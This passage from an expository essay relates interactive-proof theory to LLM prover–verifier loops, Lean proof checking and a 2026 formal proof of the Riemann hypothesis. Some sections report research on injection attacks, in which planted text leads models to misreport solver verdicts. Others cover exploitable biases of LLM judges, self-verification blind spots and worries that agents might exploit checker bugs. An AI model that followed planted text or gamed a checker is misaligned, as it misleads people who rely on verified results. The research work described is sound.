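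A second reading with a slightly different prompt can catch errors that the first misses by chance, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the prompt style, or even the model family, did not eliminate shared errors.

The prover can share the verifier's errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, so replacing both agents with better models would not necessarily make their remaining errors more independent. When both agents are GPT-5, a false step that convinced the prover may well convince the verifier. The graph protocol avoids this problem because its verifier uses coin tosses that the prover could not predict even if both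 ran the same program.

### Hidden reasoning and zero knowledge

In Prover–Verifier Deliberation, the two models keep separate conversation histories. The verifier sees only what the prover submits, not its private reasoning, and the prover does not see how the verifier reaches its judgments. Sedoc and colleagues write that this "mirrors the zero-knowledge property", because it gives the prover less opportunity to tailor its replies to how the verifier decides.

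In a zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced together with interactive proofs, the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The formal test is whether an efficient program, called a simulator, could produce a convincing record of the whole conversation without the prover's help. The graph protocol passes this test if the verifier follows the rules, because the verifier knows which graph it picked and could have written down the prover's correct answer itself.

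Sedoc and colleagues' reason is that they want to hide the verifier's judgment from the prover, whereas zero knowledge hides information from the verifier. Hiding the prover's private reasoning does fit that aim, but the verifier still learns several sub-claims and an argument for the answer, which is far more than zero knowledge allows.

Private coins are a closer match because the verifier hides them from the prover so that the prover cannot prepare for the test, but the match is still only partial. In the graph protocol, the prover cannot work out the coin toss even if it knows the verifier's entire program. By contrast, a prover that knows which language model and prompt the verifier uses could run its own copy and try replies until it finds one the copy usually accepts, even if the prover and verifier have separate histories.

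In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues treat the two ideas separately. Their human verifier keeps a private record of the checks drawn, their results and the evidence so far. They discuss zero knowledge in an appendix, as protection for the prover's private state, such as a model's weights and the documents it has retrieved. They prove that, under some technical conditions, if a full conversation has the zero-knowledge property, it keeps that property when stopped as soon as there is enough evidence. They do not show that any real conversation with a language model has the property.

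### Random checks from a complete list

The conference-schedule example in the same paper shows how a conversation with a language model can meet all four premises. The model claims that a schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser turns this claim into a complete list of J requirements, all of which must hold. For ten sessions, J is 100. Each session has one requirement, that it fits the recorded availability of its speakers and room. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two, one ruling out a room clash and the other a speaker clash.

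In each round, the organiser draws one requirement from the list at random, with every requirement equally likely regardless of earlier draws. The model must cite the relevant records and use them to show that the requirement holds. The check passes only if the cited records match the originals and the requirement does hold. Suppose a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these sessions do not overlap, the check fails whatever the model replies.

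If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement on the list fails, and each draw finds it with probability at least 1/J. For a false claim and an organiser who makes no mistakes, this gives

Pr[a check passes] ≤ 1 − 1/J

Pr[n checks in a row pass] ≤ (1 − 1/J)ⁿ

These limits hold for every prover, including one that adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far. They depend on the complete list, the fixed records and the random draw, so the organiser does not have to judge how reliable the language model is.

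A known chance of detection can still be small. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser needs 299 passed checks to bring the error below 5%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it takes 332 if the organiser carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time. Going through the list once would take 100 checks and, without mistakes, would settle the question. Random selection is more useful when a false claim breaks many requirements. If 20 of the 100 failed, 14 random checks would be enough for the same 5%. The graph protocol and Freivalds' test need few repetitions because a false claim fails on at least half of the possible coin tosses.

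The organiser can also follow up on suspicious entries without losing the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues have the organiser draw at random from the list with a fixed probability λ in each round, and choose the question otherwise. Each round then has at least a λ/J chance of detection, even if the chosen questions never find anything. The choice between the two kinds of question is a private coin. The model sees only the question and not how it was selected, so it cannot answer carefully only on the random draws.

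Prover–Verifier Deliberation could easily add a random draw by using an ordinary random number generator to choose one of the prover's five sub-claims, instead of choosing the one that looks most doubtful. The draw would have a known distribution, be independent of the prover and be fresh each time. But the chance of detection would be 1/5 only if every wrong answer came with at least one false sub-claim and the verifier always recognised it when it was drawn. The prover writes the sub-claims, and it can offer five true ones that do not prove its answer. The organiser of the conference avoids this problem by writing the list from the schedule before the conversation begins, so the model cannot influence what is on it.

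## Loops that end in a proof checker

In Le Duc and Liberti's protocol, after GPT-5 answers YES, the proof checker Lean must still accept a formal version of the proof. Lean uses no randomness, and a verifier without randomness can check no more by interacting with a prover than by reading a single written proof.

### Without coins, one message is enough

Suppose a deterministic verifier V questions a prover over many rounds and then accepts or rejects a claim x. Each question depends only on x and the replies so far, so a prover that knows V's program can work out the whole exchange in advance and send it as a single message. The recipient runs V on the replies to check that V would ask those questions and then accept. If x is true, a good prover can send an exchange that passes this check. If x is false, no such exchange exists, because a prover could give the same replies and make V accept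 with probability 1, while soundness allows at most 1/3. The exchange has polynomial length and takes polynomial time to check, so it is a short proof of the kind that defines NP.

Arora and Barak add that letting the verifier toss coins does not help either if the soundness error has to be exactly zero. In that case, a sequence of coin tosses that makes the verifier accept exists exactly when the claim is true, and the prover can send that sequence along with the exchange. Random challenges therefore reach beyond NP only because the verifier tolerates a small chance of accepting a false claim.

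### The loop as a search for one certificate

Lean reads a file and accepts or rejects it, without sending queries to the prover. The question "does T have a formal proof of at most n steps?" is of the NP type, since the proof is the certificate and a program can check it in time polynomial in n and the length of T. For Lean, n has to limit the checker's work as well as the length of the file, because a short Lean proof can require a long computation.

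Le Duc and Liberti also connect their protocol with NP by considering a restriction to theorems that assert the existence of some set or relation, such as a valid colouring of a given graph. Ronald Fagin proved that statements of this form correspond to NP problems. Le Duc and Liberti don't expect much from the idea, since specialised solvers already exist for such problems. The connection with NP doesn't require the restriction, because whether a theorem has a proof of limited length is an NP question whatever the theorem is about.

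The opposite claim, that T has no proof of at most n steps, is harder to establish. Because IP contains coNP, a powerful enough prover could convince a verifier of it by answering random challenges, but a Lean proof of it might have to be extremely long.

When Lean checks the final proof, an unreliable prover can waste time but cannot get a false statement accepted. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove a general version of this. In their model, one program proposes candidate proofs up to some limit, and another checks each candidate without error. The loop therefore never accepts a statement that has no proof, however bad the proposer. Its only mistakes are giving up on statements that do have proofs. If proofs can be any length, it gives up on infinitely many such statements, however good the proposer. If there were only finitely many, adding them to the program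 as a list of exceptions would let it decide exactly which statements have proofs, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* describes a system in which a language-model reviewer must approve each solution. For mathematical problems, a tool called Comparator must also accept the proof. Comparator runs Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every step. Using GPT-5.6 in this system, Zhang and colleagues solved 251 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, a benchmark of research-level theorems. The model's official score without the system was 112. The loop more than doubled the number of proofs found, but it did not make an accepted proof more trustworthy, because that depends on the checker.

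### What Proposition 3.1 guarantees

Le Duc and Liberti state a guarantee for their protocol in Proposition 3.1. Once the loop has accepted an informal proof P of a theorem T, the prover translates P into a Lean proof π. A human compares the premises and conclusion of π with those of T, and Lean checks π. According to the proposition, if both accept, π is a valid proof of T, assuming that neither the human nor Lean ever makes a mistake.

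The proposition holds because the human has confirmed that π has the right premises and conclusion, and Lean has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises. The argument doesn't use GPT-5's verdict on P, so the proposition would still hold if the verifier in the loop approved everything.

The guarantee covers the formal proof π but not the informal proof P. Suppose T is the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even. P might rest on the false claim that every odd number is prime, while π represents the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them to get 2(a + b + 1). The human confirms that the premises and conclusion are right, and Lean accepts the algebra, so the protocol returns a worthless informal proof along with a valid formal one.

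Le Duc and Liberti call the proposition "almost trivial" and say they included it to make this point. Even so, when they describe the protocol, they treat P as valid once Lean has accepted π, which is more than the proposition supports. Someone would have to read all of P to vouch for it, and they left out that step to keep the human's work small. They had not finished the human checks when they published the paper, so even the weaker guarantee did not yet apply to the results they announced.

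### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The human's task sounds easy, but a formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are hard to see. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. It defines a statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

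Mistakenly allowing zeros in a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem would do little harm, because the statement would be false and a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone excluded zeros but accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, a prover could use Fermat's own argument for fourth powers, and Lean would correctly accept the proof even though it doesn't establish the full theorem.

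Some statements are also far longer than two lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions when the Xena post appeared. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions used in its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. According to the post, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the one with the zeros, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

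### Axioms and bugs in the checker

Someone who compares only the premises and conclusion can also miss an extra axiom. Lean lets a file declare new axioms, and a proof that uses one compiles like any other. A file could even declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then cite it. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

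The assumption that the checker never makes mistakes proved too strong in 2026. In August, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two accounts of bugs that affected its soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. If even an obscure bug lets through a proof of a contradiction, the checker can be led to accept any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

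Some people worried that an agent asked for a difficult proof might instead exploit a bug in the proof checker. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had never seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He responded to such bugs by supervising Anthropic's language model Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one.

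This result has the form that soundness requires, because it covers every file anyone could submit. It still leaves some things to trust. A bug in the compiler could make con-leche behave differently from the program in the proof, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in another language, Rust. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so the argument for con-leche partly relies on the program that con-leche is meant to back up.

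### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far too long for referees to read.

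The statement, by contrast, fits on one line. For every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it a value there. The statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described their work on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have written it to suit a proof that did not yet exist.

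Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had finished most of his checks by that evening. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He also exported the proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes in a format other checkers can read. Nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's kernel, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Another checker, lean4lean, went through the files one by one and at first stopped on five because they required very long computations, but it accepted those too after Sutherland raised its limit.

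On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. The communities also had to check that nothing in the 17 million lines changed the meaning of "Riemann hypothesis". They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imports nothing from Alpöge's library, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matches it exactly. The checkers worked only from the exported proof, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them.

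Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and got the same result. He describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), along with his check of a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, had posted that proof on 25 November. Six checkers accepted this second certificate of the Riemann hypothesis, which has about 76,000 lines. The first is more than 200 times as long.

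The guarantee does not yet cover a proof that people can read. In the terms of Proposition 3.1, mathematicians have π and are still working on P. With help from several language models, Rubinstein is writing a guide to the original argument in the style of classical number theory. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. These gaps in the guide cast no doubt on the theorem.

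### From the checked result to the sentence people read

Most people who rely on a checked result will read only a sentence about it, not the formal proof. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) study how that sentence can go wrong when a language model writes it. They use a solver, a program that decides whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula "(x or y) and not x and not y" is unsatisfiable because no choice makes it true. The model's account of the solver's verdict goes unchecked, even though a second program can check the verdict itself.

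Huang and Deng gave language models a formula with its correct, checked verdict and asked them to report the conclusion. They planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it, such as a claim that the verdict came from an outdated version of the problem. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters reported the opposite of the verdict in 295 of 480 trials, or 61%. They almost never did so without the planted text. In more than half of these failures, the model repeated the verdict correctly but still drew the opposite conclusion, so software that only compared the repeated verdict with the original would not have detected them. Telling the models not to trust the formula or the note reduced the failure rate to 14%, but a note written to counter that warning raised it to 43%.

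These were small models under deliberate attack, so a stronger model summarising a Lean proof may do much better. But the prose can also differ from the checked result without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it did.

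For yes-or-no questions, Huang and Deng close the gap by having a fixed program, instead of the language model, turn the checked verdict into the final answer. The nearest equivalent for a theorem would be to show readers the exact formal statement that Lean checked. Readers could then be sure what had been proved, but they would have to interpret the statement themselves, a task assigned to an infallible human in Proposition 3.1.

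## The prover's randomness and computing power

Le Duc and Liberti's second reason for calling their loop only an analogy is that the prover, like the verifier, is probabilistic. A probabilistic prover does not put the loop outside the theory, because the 1985 definition let both machines toss coins. A short averaging argument also shows that a prover gains nothing by tossing them.

### Why random choices don't help a prover

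Take a fixed verifier and a fixed claim, and suppose the prover draws all its random numbers, s, before the conversation starts. Once s is known, every reply follows from the messages so far, so the prover behaves like one particular deterministic prover, Pₛ. A sampling prover is therefore a lottery over deterministic provers. Let a(s) be the probability, over the verifier's coins, that the verifier accepts when it faces Pₛ. Then

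Pr [V accepts the sampling prover] = average of a(s) over s ≤ largest a(s)

A sampling prover amounts to a random choice among deterministic provers, and at least one of those does as well as the sampling prover. So if no deterministic prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3, no sampling prover can either. Completeness is also preserved, because if a sampling prover gets a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, so does some deterministic one. Arora and Barak conclude that allowing provers to use randomness does not change the class IP, and they leave the proof as an exercise.

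Suppose a prover with a false claim has prepared two versions of a written argument and must submit one before the verifier draws one of 20 questions about it. Version A survives 5 of the questions and version B survives 3 others, so their chances of acceptance are 25% and 15%. Choosing between them by tossing a fair coin gives a 20% chance, and no other weighting gives more than 25%. The prover could do better only if its choice depended on the question. If it knew the question in advance, it could submit whichever version survived it and pass on 8 of the 20 questions, or 40%, which is more than the definition allows. The averaging argument therefore holds only if the prover's random numbers are independent of the verifier's coins, which they are as long as the operator doesn't start both agents from the same random seed.

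The inequality also limits what anyone can learn by testing a verifier on sampled proofs. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 flawed proofs of a false theorem, and the verifier accepts 999 of them with probability 1% each and the other with probability 95%. The average acceptance probability is about 1.1%, but the soundness error is at least 95%. A prover that could find the proof with the 95% acceptance probability would submit it every time.

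### The best possible prover

For any fixed verifier, a program can find the prover's best strategy by searching the tree of all possible conversations. It starts at the ends, where the verifier has accepted or rejected, and works backwards. Where the prover speaks, the program picks the reply with the highest chance of eventual acceptance. Where the verifier speaks, the program averages the chance of acceptance over the verifier's possible messages, weighting each by the share of coin sequences that would produce it at that point. The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can get the claim accepted.

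The search takes exponential time but little memory. With ten rounds and replies of 100 bits, the prover has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of replies, but the program examines one branch at a time and stores only that branch and some running totals. Polynomial memory is therefore enough to find the best prover and check whether it succeeds. This proves the easier half of IP = PSPACE, that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE.

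Arora and Barak note that the definition allows even provers that compute functions no program can compute, but such a prover would do no better than one that uses exhaustive search. Goldreich (2017) adds, in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, that some problems in PSPACE need a prover about as powerful as this search, because running the best prover against the verifier decides the problem. For a verifier built on GPT-5, the search would mean trying every text the verifier could read and keeping the most persuasive. Nobody could carry that out, but the soundness condition still covers a prover that submits the resulting text.

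### Zero knowledge, where the prover needs coins

The prover's randomness does matter if the proof has to keep something secret. In *Gödel in Cryptography*, Ilango gives the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that his Sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing the solution. A zero-knowledge proof does this, because an efficient simulator could have produced everything Bob sees without Alice's help.

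*Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, describes a protocol for a similar puzzle. The prover claims that it can colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In each round, it shuffles the three colours at random, encrypts each vertex's colour separately and sends the results, which work like locked boxes. The verifier picks an edge at random, the prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

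If no such colouring exists, at least one edge fails whatever the prover put in the boxes. With ten edges, each round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/10, so the chance that a false claim survives 100 rounds is less than one in 30,000. A verifier facing an honest prover sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have written down itself. If the prover did not shuffle the colours, each round would reveal the true colours of two vertices, and the verifier could eventually learn the whole colouring.

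Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that this need for randomness is general. A deterministic prover can give a zero-knowledge proof only for problems in BPP, the class that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide with a small chance of error. The verifier can solve those problems without a prover. The result uses a strong form of zero knowledge, in which the verifier learns nothing new even if it starts with outside information.

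Their proof uses the simulator in place of the prover. The verifier tosses its coins, keeps them secret and runs the simulator to get the prover's opening message. It works out its first question from the coins, then runs the simulator again with that question fixed to get the reply, and continues this way until the conversation ends. A deterministic prover has only one possible reply at each point, so the pieces from the separate runs fit together into one conversation. If the claim is true, that conversation very probably ends in acceptance. If it is false, the verifier very probably rejects, because the simulator has no access to the coins and so is like any other cheating prover. The verifier can therefore decide whether the claim is true without a prover. The method fails with a randomised prover, because each run could begin with a different set of locked boxes.

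The restriction depends on how much outside information the verifier has. In *Characterizing Deterministic-Prover Zero Knowledge*, Bitansky and Choudhuri showed that deterministic provers can achieve zero knowledge for every problem in NP if a limit on that information is known in advance. Their construction relies on strong cryptographic assumptions and is sound only against provers with limited computing power. They left open whether soundness against all provers is possible.

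The averaging argument also needs more care in a proof of knowledge, where the prover has to show that it knows a solution, not only that one exists. In *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich found that replacing a probabilistic prover with a deterministic one is not enough by itself here, although they could close the gap in all natural cases.

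None of this counts against a language-model prover. A mathematician who runs a revision loop wants to read the proof, so has no use for secrecy. Where the prover's randomness matters, the theory requires it, contrary to what Le Duc and Liberti feared.

### What limited computing power changes

In the theory, the prover can compute anything, while a language model has limited computing power. Their remark doesn't mention this difference, which is more serious and affects soundness and completeness in opposite ways.

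Limiting the prover's computing power can only make soundness easier to achieve, because a verifier that no prover can fool can't be fooled by GPT-5 either. A designer may therefore require only that no prover with limited computing power can get a false claim accepted. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument, and reserve "proof" for protocols that are sound against all provers. The usual definition limits provers to those that can be implemented by polynomial-size circuits, which are roughly equivalent to polynomial-time programs with some extra information built in for each input length.

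Many arguments rely on hash functions, which turn a long file into a short code. The prover sends the code first, and the verifier then asks about parts of the file. An all-powerful prover could find several files with the same code and choose among them after seeing the question. A limited prover can't, if finding two such files is as hard as cryptographers believe. Relying on this assumption allows shorter messages, but it can make errors harder to reduce. Sending many challenges at once always reduces the error of an interactive proof, as in the test with 24 shuffled graphs. Goldreich warns that this sometimes fails for arguments, and the parties may have to repeat the protocol one run after another.

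Nobody has proved without assumptions that arguments and proofs are different. Goldreich shows that if some protocol is sound against limited provers but not against all provers, then some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits. Most theorists believe such problems exist, but whether they do is a long-standing open question.

The prover in a language-model loop has limited computing power, but that alone does not make the loop an argument. In a typical argument, someone has shown that a prover able to cheat could also solve a problem believed to be intractable, such as finding two different files with the same hash. Nobody has linked fooling GPT-5 to such a problem, and fooling it may not be hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that language-model judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and that a prover could exploit this. They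 therefore allow a model as the checker in their protocol only if there is a limit, whatever the prover's strategy, on how often it passes a false claim.

Completeness means that for each true claim some prover can convince the verifier, but we may not be able to build that prover. Gozon and Tian note that, for language models, the honest prover exists but completeness "does not tell us how to compute it". If the verifier rejects a claim, the claim may therefore still be true, and GPT-5 may just not be good enough to prove it.

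### Honest provers that run in polynomial time

Whether a prover with limited computing power can convince the verifier depends partly on what help it gets. In the graph protocol, the prover needs only a way to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, since it can compare each shuffled graph with G₀. In many cryptographic uses, the prover already holds a short proof, such as the record of a computation it has just carried out, and needs only polynomial time to convince the verifier. GPT-5 has neither kind of help in a revision loop, where it is given the theorem and has to find the proof.

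Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly-efficient interactive proofs for provers that must do all the work themselves. Such a proof adds two conditions to the usual definition:

- The honest prover runs in polynomial time.
- The verifier runs in almost linear time, meaning not much longer than it takes to read the input.

Only the honest prover has to be efficient, and soundness still has to hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* builds on this idea for AI oversight, because AI models are powerful but limited.

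In an example adapted from Goldreich, someone claims that no five people in a network of 1,000 all know one another. Five names would be enough to refute the claim if it were false, but there is no equally obvious short proof if it is true. There are more than eight trillion groups of five to check. Checking them all still takes polynomial time, because the number of groups grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of people. In the doubly-efficient proof, the prover does work on that scale. The verifier asks a series of random questions, and its work grows only slightly faster than the list of who knows whom, which here covers about half a million pairs.

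Other constructions cover much wider classes of problems. One handles computations that many processors could finish quickly in parallel, and another handles those that run in polynomial time with little memory. But every problem with a doubly-efficient proof lies in BPP, because one program can run both the prover and the verifier and check whether the verifier accepts. The verifier could therefore solve any such problem alone in polynomial time, and the prover only lets it finish faster.

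Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n steps is as hard as any problem in NP. If a polynomial-time prover could convince a verifier whenever such a proof exists, all of NP would lie in BPP, which most theorists think is false. A language model may still prove a large share of the theorems people care about, but a completeness theorem covering every provable statement is unlikely.

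### When the prover and verifier are the same model

Interactive proofs are usually described as having a strong prover and a weak verifier, whereas Le Duc and Liberti use GPT-5 for both. The definition does not require the prover to be stronger. Soundness covers every prover, including those weaker than the verifier. If Arthur could find the seating himself, he would not need Merlin, but his check of Merlin's seating would be just as reliable.

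The definition also does not require the prover to be deceptive. A false step made by mistake and one planted deliberately may be the same text, in which case the verifier is equally likely to accept either. A proven bound on the soundness error covers both cases. Without one, how often the verifier accepts false steps depends heavily on the prover, and a model's own mistakes seem to be among the hardest for it to catch.

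*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides the clearest measurements, using questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, in fresh conversations that did not reveal which model had written the answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, even after a statistical adjustment for lenient verifiers and for models whose errors tend to be convincing. At those odds, a verifier that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

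*QED* (2026), which describes an open-source system for research-level proofs, reports a similar problem in mathematics but gives no numbers. The system at first used one model, in separate calls, to write proofs and to check them. The verifier often missed subtle flaws and so accepted more wrong proofs, and the developers moved to a more independent verification stage. Le Duc and Liberti start a new conversation for each verdict, which keeps the prover's reasoning out of the verifier's context but does not change the habits that both instances learned in training.

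The effect may arise because a model's own errors are plausible to it, rather than because it recognises and favours its own work. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers it had not produced and found that its judgment depended on how plausible they were. The model then changed its answer in 75% of trials with the most plausible wrong answers, 93% with less plausible ones and 99% with answers unrelated to the question. A model's own errors are plausible to it because it has just chosen them over the alternatives. That would explain the results on medical images, but the problem would remain for a revision loop, where the verifier sees mainly errors of this kind.

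Training can reduce the problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions.

A verifier stronger than the prover should also catch more mistakes, and the definition allows one. But using one gives up part of the arrangement's appeal, which is that a weak party can rely on a strong one. The operator also still has a false-accept rate only for a particular pair of models. Zhang and colleagues make their tests harder by instructing the prover to defend a wrong answer, which exposes weaknesses that a prover meant to answer correctly might never expose. A more capable prover could still expose others, so the operator has to measure the rate again whenever the prover improves.

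## What the number of rounds means in complexity theory

The definition of an interactive proof requires a limit on the number of rounds. This conflicts with Le Duc and Liberti's third reason, that a loop with at most N repetitions is unlikely to be admissible in IP.

### Every interactive proof has a limit

The verifier's running time is at most some polynomial p(n) in the input length n. It spends at least one step on each message it sends or reads, so the two parties can exchange at most p(n) messages. Sur (2022) points out in *VDF ⊆ PSPACE* that the same time limit restricts the length of the verifier's messages. In Babai and Moran's (1988) full account of Arthur–Merlin games, the program that judges the game also computes the number of messages from the input before play begins.

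A loop with N = 15 meets this requirement even if it stops early, at the first YES, because the parties could fill the remaining turns with blank messages.

A capped loop can stop before proving a true theorem, which may have worried Le Duc and Liberti. This does not violate completeness, because a prover with unlimited computing power could submit a correct proof in the first iteration.

### IP[k] and AM[k]

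The number of messages allowed can still affect which problems have interactive proofs. IP[k] is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with at most k messages, counting those of both parties. AM[k] is the corresponding class for public-coin proofs in which the verifier sends the first message. The limit k can be a fixed number or a function of n, such as n². IP contains every problem that is in IP[k] for some polynomial k.

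Many papers count each message as a round, while others count a question and its reply as one round. Babai and Moran's paper therefore describes the protocols for the class AM = AM[2] as having two messages, while *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) describes them as having one round. The revision loop with 15 iterations has at most 29 messages: 15 proofs and 14 reports of flaws. The last verdict is the verifier's decision, so it does not count as a message.

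Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion from private to public coins adds only a few messages. Babai and Moran give the result as IP[k] ⊆ AM[k + 2], while Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, allow four extra messages. The difference has no effect on the classes, because Babai and Moran proved that, for any polynomially bounded t(n) of at least 2,

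AM[t(n) + 1] = AM[t(n)]

AM[2·t(n)] = AM[t(n)]

The first equation is the Collapse Theorem. Applied repeatedly, it reduces any fixed number of messages to two, so AM[k] = AM for every constant k ≥ 2. The second is the Speedup Theorem, which also covers protocols whose number of messages grows with the input. For example, it can turn a protocol with 8n messages into one with n.

### Why the order of messages can change

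The proof of the Collapse Theorem lets Arthur speak before Merlin and then compensates for the advantage this gives Merlin. The simplest case starts with a protocol in which Merlin sends one message and Arthur then tosses coins to check it. The class MA consists of the problems that have such a protocol.

Suppose Merlin's message has 10 bits, so he has 1,024 possible messages. Arthur first repeats his check until each of these messages would get a false claim accepted with probability at most 1/4,096. Now let Arthur reveal his coins first. Merlin can look for a message that passes with those particular coins, but the share of coin sequences for which any such message exists is at most

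1,024 × 1/4,096 = 1/4

If the claim is true, Merlin's original message still works for nearly all coin sequences. Arthur can therefore go first, so MA is contained in AM.

In a longer protocol, swapping two messages puts messages from the same party next to each other, and they can merge. If A is a message from Arthur and M is one from Merlin, swapping the middle pair of AMAM gives AAMM, which merges into AM.

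Each swap makes the messages longer, because Arthur has to repeat his checks. In Selman and Sengupta's version of the argument, m messages of at most l bits become a two-message protocol in which Arthur uses on the order of lᵐ⁻¹ random bits. For a fixed m this is a polynomial in l, which is enough for the theorem. But for 29 messages of 1,000 bits, Arthur would need about 10⁸⁴ random bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers still use the reduction as a theoretical tool. In *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026), it raises the verifier's running time to a power that depends on the original number of rounds.

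If the number of messages grows with n, the exponent grows too, and the verifier's running time is no longer polynomial. Babai and Moran avoided this in the Speedup Theorem by having Arthur and Merlin play many copies of the game in parallel for a few moves. Arthur then picks one copy at random, and they continue with only that copy. This keeps the number of copies from multiplying at every swap, but it reduces the number of messages only by a constant factor. William Aiello, Shafi Goldwasser and Johan Håstad constructed an oracle relative to which no larger reduction is possible in general.

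A two-message protocol also has a practical advantage. Babai and Moran suggest that people could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and use it as Arthur's message. Merlin's reply could then be preserved for later generations to check against the same string. This approach doesn't work if Arthur has to toss new coins after Merlin replies.

### Could two messages be enough for all of PSPACE?

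Since IP = PSPACE, every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Theorists doubt that a fixed number of messages is enough for all of these problems, because if it were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. An NP claim has the form "there is a y that passes this check", and a coNP claim has the form "every y passes this check". The second level contains claims such as "there is a y such that, for every z, the pair passes this check", and also claims that start with "for every" instead. Higher levels add more alternations, and every level lies inside PSPACE. The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, more alternations add no new problems. Most theorists expect that it does not collapse.

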